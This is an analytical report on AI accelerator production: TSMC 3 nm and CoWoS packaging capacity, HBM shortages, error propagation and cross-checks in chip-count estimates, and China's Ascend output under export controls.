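TSMC has raised 3 nm output, though not by enough. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, put it at up to 175,000 wafers a month in June, about a third more than in late 2025. Revenue from 3 nm has grown faster. It made up 33% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. That is about $13 billion if wafers were still 85% of TSMC's total revenue, compared with $8 billion at the end of 2025. Part of the increase may come from higher prices, which would fit a shortage, but output could also have risen further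 since June.

TSMC doesn't normally add capacity for a process once it has reached its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. On its October 2026 earnings call, it said that a new factory in Tainan would start production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers.

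### Packaging and memory in late 2026

Packaging didn't ease as much as Chiam and colleagues expected. Wei told analysts in July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC, 2026). He was answering a question about Intel's rival EMIB packaging, which he welcomed because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. His reasoning makes sense only if some customers could get logic wafers but not the packaging for them. By September, 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply (Chen, 2026).

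The memory makers describe an even larger shortage. SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were in effect sold out through 2029, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM and was still getting requests for more. It expects supply to stay tight in 2028, partly because the next generations of HBM use larger dies, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026).

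Suppliers benefit from talking up demand, and customers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Wei said he believed what each customer told him about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". The claim that demand is twice supply is therefore better evidence of a shortage than of its size.

Profits are harder to exaggerate. Micron and SK Hynix reported operating margins of about 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Micron, SK hynix Report Record Results as AI Memory Supply Remains Constrained* (2026). These margins cover all the memory the companies sell, so they show that DRAM in general is scarce, but not that HBM is scarcer than other DRAM.

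The best evidence that memory has limited output is that customers are changing their designs to use less of it. SK Hynix confirmed that some were switching to eight-layer stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply. Using less memory in each accelerator increases production only if there are enough logic wafers and packaging for the extra accelerators, so these customers presumably expect memory to run out first. They may also be switching because they worry about delays to twelve-layer HBM4E. SK Hynix pointed out that its HBM4E dies hold more than its HBM4 dies, which offsets much of the capacity lost by using fewer layers.

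### Substrates, circuit boards and power

Every package needs a substrate, so a shortage of substrates could stop production even if TSMC had all the other parts. Borecraft's blog post *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* cites an estimate that supplies of high-end glass cloth, a substrate material, would fall more than 40% short in the second half of 2026. This is a reason to watch substrates, but it doesn't show that packaging lines have stopped for lack of them.

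Broadcom has named circuit boards and optical components as limits on its supply, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). These parts go into the systems around the accelerator, so a shortage delays installation and can leave finished accelerators in storage.

Power also limits how many accelerators companies can run, but it affects production only if they cut their orders. Borecraft cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 30 to 50% of the data-center capacity planned for 2026 would slip to 2028. But in January, cloud companies told Wei that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. TSMC later sent its own teams to check American data centers and their power supply. After allowing for power and customers' finances, it still expected demand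 to exceed supply, and supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

So far, silicon and memory have limited production, rather than power. If power were holding back sales, unsold accelerators would be piling up, but $2.8 billion of the $4.4 billion increase in Nvidia's inventory between January and April 2026 was raw materials. In late 2026, the main limit probably varies by designer, with 3 nm wafers and packaging holding back some and memory others. Memory looks like the most likely overall limit in 2027.

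### What happens to a forecast when the limit changes

A forecast based on a part that no longer limits output is usually too high, because supply of that part keeps growing. In early 2025, an analyst could reasonably have assumed that the four companies would keep using 99% of CoWoS capacity. They used 84% in the fourth quarter, so the analyst would have overestimated their packaging use by 18% even with a perfect forecast of capacity.

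When memory limits output, a forecast also depends on how much memory each accelerator has. Suppose that in 2026 packaging and memory limit output equally, the average accelerator has 288 GB, and there is enough logic. Suppose also that in 2027 HBM volume grows by 55%, the middle of TrendForce's range, while packages stay the same size and the number of CoWoS wafers grows by 65%, as it would if TSMC reached 200,000 a month by the end of the year.

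| Average memory per accelerator in 2027 | Growth that memory allows | Growth that packaging allows | Growth in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 GB | 16% | 65% | 16% |
| 288 GB | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| 192 GB | 133% | 65% | 65% |

If TSMC instead reached 250,000 wafers a month, packaging would allow growth of 90%, but only the last row would change. In the other two cases, a report of faster CoWoS expansion would not justify raising the forecast.

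Designers can also face different limits that don't show up in world totals. Suppose one designer has enough packaging for 100 accelerators and enough memory for 60, and another has the reverse. Together they have enough of each part for 160 accelerators, but unless they can trade, they can build only 120. Long-term contracts make trading harder, and SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 customers. A forecast based on world supply therefore needs a separate check for each large designer.

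## How large are the errors, and how are estimates checked?

Using the wrong product mix can double an estimate of accelerator production, while the wrong packaging yield changes it by only a few percent. The table lists the main sources of error, from largest to smallest. Except where noted, the last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest counts as a percentage of the lowest.

| Source of error | Range | Difference in the count |
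|---|---|---|
| Product mix | all H200s or all B300s, from the same memory | 104% |
| Logic yield | 50–85% of dies | 70% |
| Allocation among customers | 595,000–850,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026 | 43% |
| HBM prices | $12–17 per GB | 42% |
| Accelerator prices | low or high end for every Nvidia product | 29% |
| Packages per wafer | 25–31 for an H100-size package | 24% |
| Timing | capacity growing all year or only from July | 18% |
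| Inventory | 1.0–1.4 million unsold Blackwells | 9% of Nvidia's 2025 sales |
| Packaging yield | 95–99% | 4% |

No single count has all of these errors. Logic yield matters only if the analyst starts from logic wafers, and a count based on packaging capacity doesn't use prices. The table also leaves out plain mistakes, such as treating an exit rate as the year's average.

The figure for product mix is an extreme case, since analysts know that Nvidia sells several products. But the forecast mix can change a lot even when the forecast total barely changes. In April 2026 TrendForce raised Blackwell's share of Nvidia's high-end shipments for the year from 61% to 71%, but cut its forecast of total growth only from 26.8% to about 26%. Google's mix is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Google received 131,000 v6e TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with a range of 29,000 to 229,000.

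### Nvidia's share of the wafers

Forecasters disagree widely about how many CoWoS wafers Nvidia would use in 2026:

- Morgan Stanley forecast 595,000 in July 2025, with about 510,000 of them from TSMC, according to SemiMedia.
- Castellano, in *TSMC and advanced packaging surge fueled by NVIDIA*, gave nearly 678,000.
- JPMorgan forecast 700,000, according to iTiger.
- Morgan Stanley gave 780,000 in a later forecast of demand from TSMC's main CoWoS customers.
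- DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*.

Part of the spread arises because the estimates were made at different times. Morgan Stanley's figure rose by 31% as its forecasts of TSMC's capacity rose. The figures also cover different things, as some are bookings and others are forecasts of use. Morgan Stanley's later forecast includes Nvidia's switch chips and Vera processors, and the bank expects Vera alone to need more than 100,000 wafers.

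Analysts also disagree about how many chips each wafer produces. UBS expected 7.4 million accelerators, according to Wccftech, while Morgan Stanley originally expected 5.4 million. Castellano also gives 7.4 million, probably taken from UBS. That figure works out to 11 accelerators per wafer, compared with Morgan Stanley's nine.

### How errors combine

When an analyst multiplies several uncertain inputs, the errors partly offset each other, because one input may be too high while another is too low. If the errors are independent and fairly small, the combined error is roughly:

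error in the result ≈ √(a² + b² + c²)

Here a, b and c are the percentage errors in the inputs. One example is the number of packages that TSMC started for Nvidia in 2025. The ranges for Nvidia's share and for packages per wafer are assumptions for this example, and the figure of 17 packages per wafer represents a mix of Hoppers and Blackwells.

| Input | Central value | Range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
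| CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | 600,000–690,000 | ±7% |
| Nvidia's share | 58.5% | 54–63% | ±8% |
| Average packages per wafer | 17 | 14–20 | ±18% |

Multiplying the three central values gives 6.4 million packages. The low values give 4.5 million and the high values give 8.7 million, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. The formula gives an error of 21%, or a range of 5.1 million to 7.8 million.

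The formula squares each error, so the largest one dominates. Halving the errors in both wafers and share would reduce the combined error only from 21% to 19%, while halving just the error in packages per wafer would reduce it to 14%. Better information about Nvidia's product mix would therefore improve this estimate more than better information about TSMC's capacity.

The formula for combining independent errors gives too small a result when one wrong assumption shifts several numbers in the same direction. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s, and each quarter has an error of about ±16%. If the four errors were independent, the error in the annual total would be only about ±8%. But Epoch AI uses the same price range, $25,000 to $32,000, for the whole year. If the true average price was at either end of that range, every quarterly count and the annual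 total would be off by about 12% in the same direction.

### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation combines errors by repeated random sampling. In the example above, a computer would pick a random value for each of the three inputs from its range, multiply the values, and record the result. After 10,000 runs, it would sort the results. The middle one is the median, and the range left after dropping the lowest 500 and the highest 500 is the 90% interval.

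This method works with lopsided ranges and with calculations that the square-root formula can't handle, such as taking the smallest of three inputs. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI gave each input a triangular distribution, in which likelihood falls steadily from the most likely value to zero at a minimum and a maximum. For AMD and TPU prices it now uses a log-normal distribution, in which a price is as likely to be twice the median as half of it. Epoch AI found that this change had little effect on its medians and intervals.

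Correlations between inputs can matter more. In the earlier analysis, Epoch AI sampled every input independently, but some inputs should move together. The B200 and B300 have the same package size, so an analyst who overestimates the number of packages per wafer for one probably overestimates it for the other. Sampling the two numbers separately lets their errors cancel when they shouldn't, which makes the interval too narrow.

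An interval can also be too wide. Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs in the first quarter of 2026 is 261,000 to 628,000. This is the sum of the low ends for the two TPU versions (232,000 plus 29,000) and the sum of the high ends (399,000 plus 229,000). If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 311,000 to 571,000. It might be narrower still, because both estimates are derived from the same revenue, so more of one version usually means fewer of the other.

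### What the interval leaves out

A simulation covers only the ranges the analyst gives it. Epoch AI's earlier analysis used a 16-week lead for logic and assumed that half of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging. Both values are outside the ranges in its newer model (8 to 14 weeks and 55 to 82%), so an interval from either model understates how uncertain these inputs are.

The Trainium2 estimate is a clearer failure. In January 2026, Epoch AI said beside its figures that it was "relatively confident" Amazon had shipped more than two million of these chips in 2024 and 2025. In February, Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. Epoch AI hadn't published an interval for the number of units, but it has one from a model based on the same data-center evidence. That interval, 1.3 million to 2.7 million, only just includes Amazon's figure. The assumption about how many chips were outside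 the two big sites was wrong, and more simulation runs would not have corrected it.

Some uncertainty ranges come from judgement alone. Epoch AI calls its ranges for Huawei's chip counts "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue model for Huawei.

Uncertainty intervals don't cover mistakes in handling data. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category in its dataset on who owns AI chips. The mistake had added about a million H100 equivalents, or 5%, to the estimated world total.

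### Checks against other analysts

To catch errors that a simulation can't, Epoch AI compares its results with outside estimates. JPMorgan's estimates of CoWoS wafers are the most detailed.

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | JPMorgan | JPMorgan's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | +3% |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | −8% |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | −5% |
| Google (JPMorgan: Broadcom), 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | +37% |
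| Google (JPMorgan: Broadcom), 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | +19% |

The Google figures differ most, partly because JPMorgan counts all of Broadcom's wafers, including those for other companies' chips. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, or roughly 12% of Broadcom's custom accelerator revenue. Removing 12% of JPMorgan's 70,000 wafers leaves about 62,000, a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. In 2025 Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's custom accelerator revenue. Taking 90% of JPMorgan's 96,000 wafers gives about 86,000, which is 7% above Epoch AI's estimate.

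Other customers therefore account for most of the gap in 2025 but less than half of it in 2024. This calculation is rough because it assumes every customer gets the same number of wafers per dollar. JPMorgan might also have included some of Broadcom's networking chips, but it doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't check.

The same confusion affects another of Epoch AI's comparisons. Epoch AI says its estimate of Google's share of CoWoS, 13%, matches a figure from SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website. But the SemiWiki post, Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, lists 13% as Broadcom's share. If Google accounted for 90% of Broadcom's wafers, Google's share would be about 12%, which is still close to Epoch AI's estimate. Global Semi Research's figure of about 80,000 wafers for Google is even closer.

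Estimates of Nvidia's 2025 wafers differ more than JPMorgan's figure for 2024 might suggest. Epoch AI estimates 377,000. Nenni attributes 63% of demand to Nvidia, which would be 406,000 of the year's 645,000 wafers. Castellano estimates 484,000, which is 28% more than Epoch AI.

DIGITIMES's forecast of 380,000 wafers for Nvidia covers only CoWoS-L, so the almost perfect match is misleading. A comparable total would also include the CoWoS-S wafers for Hoppers and would therefore be higher.

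For memory, Epoch AI compares its estimates with TrendForce's.

| Share of HBM by value, 2025 | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |

TrendForce's and Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia are very close. Gaps of two or three percentage points are proportionally larger for the smaller companies. TrendForce's estimate of AMD's share is about 40% higher than Epoch AI's, and its estimate of Amazon's share is a third higher.

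TrendForce, like Epoch AI, may not have measured memory deliveries directly. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) describes its breakdown of HBM demand among chip makers as "based on chip shipments". If the shares above come from the same work, both organizations multiplied chip counts by memory per chip. Their agreement then shows that their chip counts are similar, but both counts could be wrong.

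### How independent are the checks?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* cites agreement with "several independent analyst and industry estimates" as a reason for confidence in its annual figures. But Epoch AI took its year-end CoWoS capacities from a SemiWiki post by Nenni, and then compared its results with customer shares from the same post. The post credits those shares to SEMI Vision, a newsletter.

The post also dates from around the end of 2024, so its capacity and customer shares for 2025 were forecasts. Epoch AI's estimates are therefore close to what one newsletter expected, but this does not show that they match what TSMC later did. A few days after the post, SemiMedia (2025) published the same capacities and nearly all the same shares, crediting only "industry insights". An analyst who found both might think two sources had confirmed the numbers.

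Figures often pass through several sources. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report of a JPMorgan analysis. TrendForce's news service is separate from its research team, so a figure that others later attribute to TrendForce may be JPMorgan's.

Even estimators who do their own research may have the same sources. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* cites semiconductor equipment suppliers, and brokers also survey the supply chain. Only a few companies sell TSMC its packaging machines. If one of them misjudges TSMC's plans, a broker, a newspaper and a research firm can all publish the same error.

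Many of these estimators sell research to investors. Brokers write for clients who trade chip stocks, DIGITIMES and TrendForce sell subscriptions and reports, and SemiAnalysis relies on subscribers. This gives them a reason to publish new figures early and keep their methods private, but also a reason to be accurate, since customers who lose money on bad numbers may leave. Epoch AI publishes its code and assumptions, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

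Comparing old forecasts with later figures is another way to judge these sources. In 2023 SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to reach more than 400,000 H100s a quarter, and Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of that year is 422,000. JPMorgan's forecast for 2024 was less accurate, too low for wafers and too high for chips. It expected TSMC to end the year at 28,000 to 30,000 CoWoS wafers a month, but TSMC reached 35,000 to 40,000. It also expected TSMC to supply 4.1 to 4.2 million H100s, but Epoch AI counts only 3.6 million Hoppers sold that year, even including the H20s for China. Nvidia used some of the wafers for Blackwell, which explains part of the shortfall in Hoppers.

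Company disclosures are the best check on these estimates, and they have revealed larger errors than comparisons with analysts have. JPMorgan's figures for Nvidia and AMD are all within 8% of Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI's count of Blackwells was about 15% below the number Huang disclosed, and its original count of Trainium2 chips was 79% above Amazon's. Agreement among analysts to within 8% is therefore weak evidence that their estimates are that accurate.

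### Use cannot exceed supply

Accelerator designers can't use more memory or packaging than suppliers can provide, which puts a physical limit on any estimate. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the four American designers used $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, out of a world supply of $35.1 billion. Estimated use exceeds supply in about 5% of its simulation runs for HBM and almost none for packaging.

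The 5% means that nearly all combinations of chip counts, memory sizes and prices within Epoch AI's ranges are physically possible. It is not the probability that Epoch AI's estimate is wrong. Discarding the impossible runs would lower the top of the interval slightly.

The check can catch only overestimates. If Epoch AI had counted half as many chips, its estimates would have passed more easily. Its central estimates also leave room for the four companies to have used 11% more memory and 15% more packaging, so a moderate overestimate could pass.

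An error in one product can be much larger than that without exceeding the limit. Epoch AI's original estimate for Trainium2 was 1.1 million chips too high. Each Trainium2 has 96 GB of memory, half as much as a B200, so at $15 per gigabyte the extra chips would have needed about $1.6 billion of HBM. That is less than the unused $3.6 billion, even if Amazon had made all the extra chips in 2025.

The limit also can't be used to determine how many Blackwells Nvidia shipped. Huang's figure implies about 460,000 more than Epoch AI's model does. Those extra chips would have needed at most $2.0 billion of HBM and about 35,000 packaging wafers, and the year's supply could have covered both.

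The check is more useful for Castellano's figure of 484,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google, AMD and Amazon used about 181,000, which brings the total to about 665,000. That is 3% more than TSMC's estimated capacity, before counting other customers. Castellano may have included wafers packaged outside TSMC. DIGITIMES expected Amkor and ASE to have capacity for 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If not, the figure is probably too high, but TSMC's capacity is too uncertain to rule it out.

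The supply figures are estimates too. TrendForce projected that SK Hynix would have 52.3% of the HBM market in 2025, while Counterpoint's figures imply 57% for the third quarter. Dividing SK Hynix's HBM revenue that quarter by TrendForce's share gives a world market of $10.5 billion instead of $9.6 billion, which would lower the four companies' share from 92% to 83%. TrendForce's share is for the whole year and may be a share of bits, so it isn't necessarily better, but the difference shows how much the limit depends on one input.

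Packaging has the same problem. TechPowerUp reported a forecast of 80,000 wafers a month for 2025. If TSMC had reached that rate, it could have processed about 705,000 wafers that year, and the four companies would have used 80% of its packaging capacity instead of 87%.

### Checking what is left over

Analysts can also find errors by comparing the supply that an estimate leaves unexplained with what they know about other buyers. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers in Epoch AI's estimate used 64% of the world's HBM. That left about $2.65 billion worth for everyone else, including Chinese companies stockpiling ahead of US export controls.

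SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone. If each stack held 16 GB and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the stacks were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the unexplained HBM. In the next quarter, after the controls took effect, the unexplained amount fell to about $940 million.

This supports Epoch AI's estimates better than another analyst's chip count would, because the evidence comes from exports rather than accelerator sales. It is still a loose check. If the stacks held 24 GB each, they would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion and would account for nearly all of the remainder.

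### Why annual totals are firmer than quarterly ones

Many errors in quarterly figures come from assigning parts to the wrong quarter, and these cancel out in the annual total. Suppose that Epoch AI put $1 billion of HBM in the fourth quarter of 2025 that designers had used in the third. Correcting this would lower the four companies' share of supply in the fourth quarter from 97% to 88% and raise their share in the third from 92% to an impossible 102%, but their share for the year would stay at 90%.

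An error of this size is plausible, because Epoch AI has to guess when Nvidia made or bought the stock it held at the end of the year. The supply figures are also less reliable for single quarters, since they depend on Counterpoint's estimates of HBM market share and on an assumption of steady growth in packaging.

Annual totals can still be wrong because of errors at either end of the year, such as the January 2026 parts included in Nvidia's inventory. Errors from a wrong manufacturing time also don't cancel out when sales are growing. If sales rise by 20% every quarter, an analyst who assumes packaging starts eight weeks before a sale, when it actually starts ten weeks before, will underestimate packaging use by about 3% in every quarter and for the year as a whole.

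## How many accelerators can China make from the parts it has?

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main accelerator in 2025, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. China can get enough logic dies for well over a million 910Cs a year, but in 2026 its own factories will probably make enough HBM for only a few hundred thousand. China's total output therefore depends mostly on how much HBM it can make, how much remains of its stockpile of foreign HBM, and how many accelerators Huawei can build without HBM.

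### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei got many of its logic dies from TSMC despite US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a shell company in 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. The 910C uses two of these dies and the older 910B uses one, so the supply was enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

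Huawei didn't use up the bank quickly. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs, the two years' accelerators contained about 2 million dies. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies to make them, so TSMC's dies alone could have supplied both years. In September 2025, the same analysts expected the bank to run out within nine months.

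SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the replacements. In what they called a conservative estimate, Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7 nm and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, which could add to this capacity.

SMIC has poor yields on large dies, and outsiders can only guess how poor. Epoch AI offers an illustration. If a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip had a yield of 70%, an 800 mm² die with the same density of defects would have a yield of only 12%. The rule behind this is:

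yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

For the 910C's dies, at about 665 mm² each, the rule gives 18%. The gross-die formula puts about 77 of them on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 14 good ones. Even at that rate, 20,000 wafers a month would produce 3.3 million good dies a year, enough to start 1.6 million 910Cs. (Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could make "millions of Ascend die per month". The wafers would have room for only about 1.5 million, even with no defects, so they may have meant a year.)

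The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each. On the same assumptions, 35% of these dies would work, and a wafer would produce about 48 good ones, 3.5 times as many as for the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason.

SMIC's wafers also take longer to make than TSMC's. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. An estimate based on SMIC's wafer starts therefore needs a longer lag than one for TSMC, and capacity that SMIC adds late in the year contributes almost nothing until the following year. The longer lag changes the number of accelerators only if logic is the scarcest part.

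### The stockpile of foreign memory

The US announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung used the gap to ship the 7 million stacks mentioned earlier. Patel and colleagues put Samsung's total deliveries to China at 11.4 million stacks, and the total from all suppliers at 13 million.

They calculated that 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks each. This assumes that every package works. At a packaging yield of 80%, the stacks would supply 1.3 million 910Cs, and at 70%, only 1.1 million.

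*High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) also gives figures of 13 million stacks and 1.6 million 910Cs, although it attributes all the stacks to Samsung. These figures probably come from SemiAnalysis, so they aren't a second measurement of the stockpile.

Epoch AI used the 13 million stacks to estimate how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed that each stack held 16 GB and that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei. It then subtracted the memory in about 300,000 910Bs, which have four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, all made in late 2024 and 2025, using a packaging yield of 80%.

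| Step | Calculation | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share | 13 million × 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 80% | 1.5 million |
| Used for 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 80% | 6.1 million |
| Left for 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and finish 280,000.

This remainder is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. Huawei could still finish 410,000 910Cs if it received 90% of the stockpile instead of 80%, but only 150,000 if it received 70%. Changing the packaging yield instead, to 90% or 70%, gives the same two results.

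The number of stacks left also depends on when Chinese companies bought the 13 million. Epoch AI treats them as a stockpile from the last few months of 2024, so it subtracts only the memory used in accelerators made after that. If the 13 million also includes memory that Huawei bought and used earlier in 2024, the memory in the rest of that year's 910Bs should be subtracted too. Using SemiAnalysis's production figures for both years, Huawei would have used about 9.8 million stacks, leaving it 0.6 million, enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. That would fit Patel and colleagues' expectation that China would run short of HBM by the end of 2025.

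### Two million stacks or seven million?

With the stockpile nearly gone, Chinese production depends increasingly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, which they considered enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula's best guess for all Chinese manufacturers was about 7 million stacks, mostly HBM3, which they converted to about 600,000 accelerators.

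Grunewald and Akula call their 7 million units "dies", but their arithmetic shows they mean stacks. With eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield, 7 million stacks are enough for 612,500 accelerators. Seven million DRAM dies would make only 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators at the same yield.

The table applies the smallest-input rule to both memory forecasts, assuming the same 70% packaging yield. The highest die count comes from Patel and colleagues, who estimate that China could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its advanced logic. That implies at least 10 million good dies.

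| Good logic dies | 910Cs from 2 million stacks | 910Cs from 7 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 175,000 | 350,000 |
| 2.5 million | 175,000 | 612,500 |
| 5 million | 175,000 | 612,500 |
| 10 million | 175,000 | 612,500 |

The estimate is the same for any number of dies above 1.75 million, so an analyst could be wrong about SMIC's output by a factor of five without changing it. Switching between the two memory forecasts changes the estimate by a factor of 3.5.

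The table leaves out packaging capacity because none of these analysts gives a wafer count for China comparable to TSMC's CoWoS figures. China has large, experienced packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu. Epoch AI assumes that memory will continue to limit production through 2028, but if packaging or logic ran out first, its totals would be too high.

The rule also depends on which accelerator Huawei makes. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, has four stacks instead of eight, so 2 million suitable stacks would supply 350,000 of them at a 70% yield. But the stockpile is mostly 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, and even the smaller version of the 950DT needs 24 GB stacks. Huawei can't use its leftover 910C memory to make more 950DTs, so an analyst has to apply the rule to each product separately.

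### From CXMT's wafers to accelerators

CXMT has plenty of DRAM wafers. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025 and thought less than half of that could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But CXMT lacked the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Other Chinese companies are also building capacity to make the vertical wires and stack the chips, so CXMT does not have to do every step itself.

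Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT allocates to HBM: 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give 360,000 wafers for 2026, but most of those wafers would either never be made or not become accelerators until 2027.

A wafer takes five months to become a finished accelerator, so only wafers started by the end of July count towards 2026. If the monthly rate climbed steadily from 5,000 in January, it averaged about 12,300 over those seven months, which gives 86,000 wafers. The last five months of 2025 add at most 25,000. The result is between a quarter and a third of the simple calculation, in line with the fourfold reduction that Epoch AI found in its own model.

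Epoch AI's median estimate is that memory from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, will supply 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Working backward gives the yield that CXMT would need:

1. At a packaging yield of 80%, 240,000 accelerators with four stacks each use 1.2 million stacks.
2. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT's. CXMT would therefore have to make about 1.4 million stacks.
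3. From 86,000 to 111,000 wafers, that is 13 to 16 stacks per wafer.
4. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a wafer has room for about 400 dies of 24 Gb, or 50 eight-layer stacks. CXMT's combined yield from dies and stacking would have to be 25 to 33%.

That is close to CXMT's yield in October, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter put it at about 20 to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT's dies are probably less dense than SK Hynix's, in which case fewer fit on a wafer and the required yield would be higher.

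The number of accelerators also depends on how many layers each memory stack has. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship the 96 GB version of the 950DT in 2026 because it uses eight-layer stacks, which CXMT is more likely to be able to make than twelve-layer ones. The 144 GB version needs 50% more DRAM dies, so the dies in 240,000 of the 96 GB accelerators would be enough for only 160,000 of the 144 GB ones, even if the taller stacks failed no more often.

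### Accelerators without HBM

Half of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 have no HBM at all.

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The 430,000 910Cs include the 280,000 from the stockpile calculation above. The other 150,000 come from stockpiled memory that Epoch AI thinks Huawei saved in 2025 by using smuggled HBM. Epoch AI says its smuggling figures are speculative and should be treated as a scenario.

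The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as a 910C, but moves data only half as fast, at 1.6 terabytes a second. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, partly because the memory modules in an image said to show the 950PR sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT was also making large quantities of LPDDR, but very little HBM, when the 950PR went into production at the start of 2026.

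In September 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed this option, arguing that slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole prompt. In the next stage, decode, the model generates its answer piece by piece. Decode depends more on memory speed because the chip must read the model's weights from memory again and again, while prefill does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. Designing the 950PR for prefill let Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

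A count based on HBM would therefore miss half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 and get the trend wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025. In its estimates for 2026, the number with HBM falls slightly to 750,000, while the total nearly doubles. Patel and colleagues predicted that China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 unless it smuggled HBM. By Epoch AI's estimates, they were roughly right about accelerators with HBM but wrong about the total.

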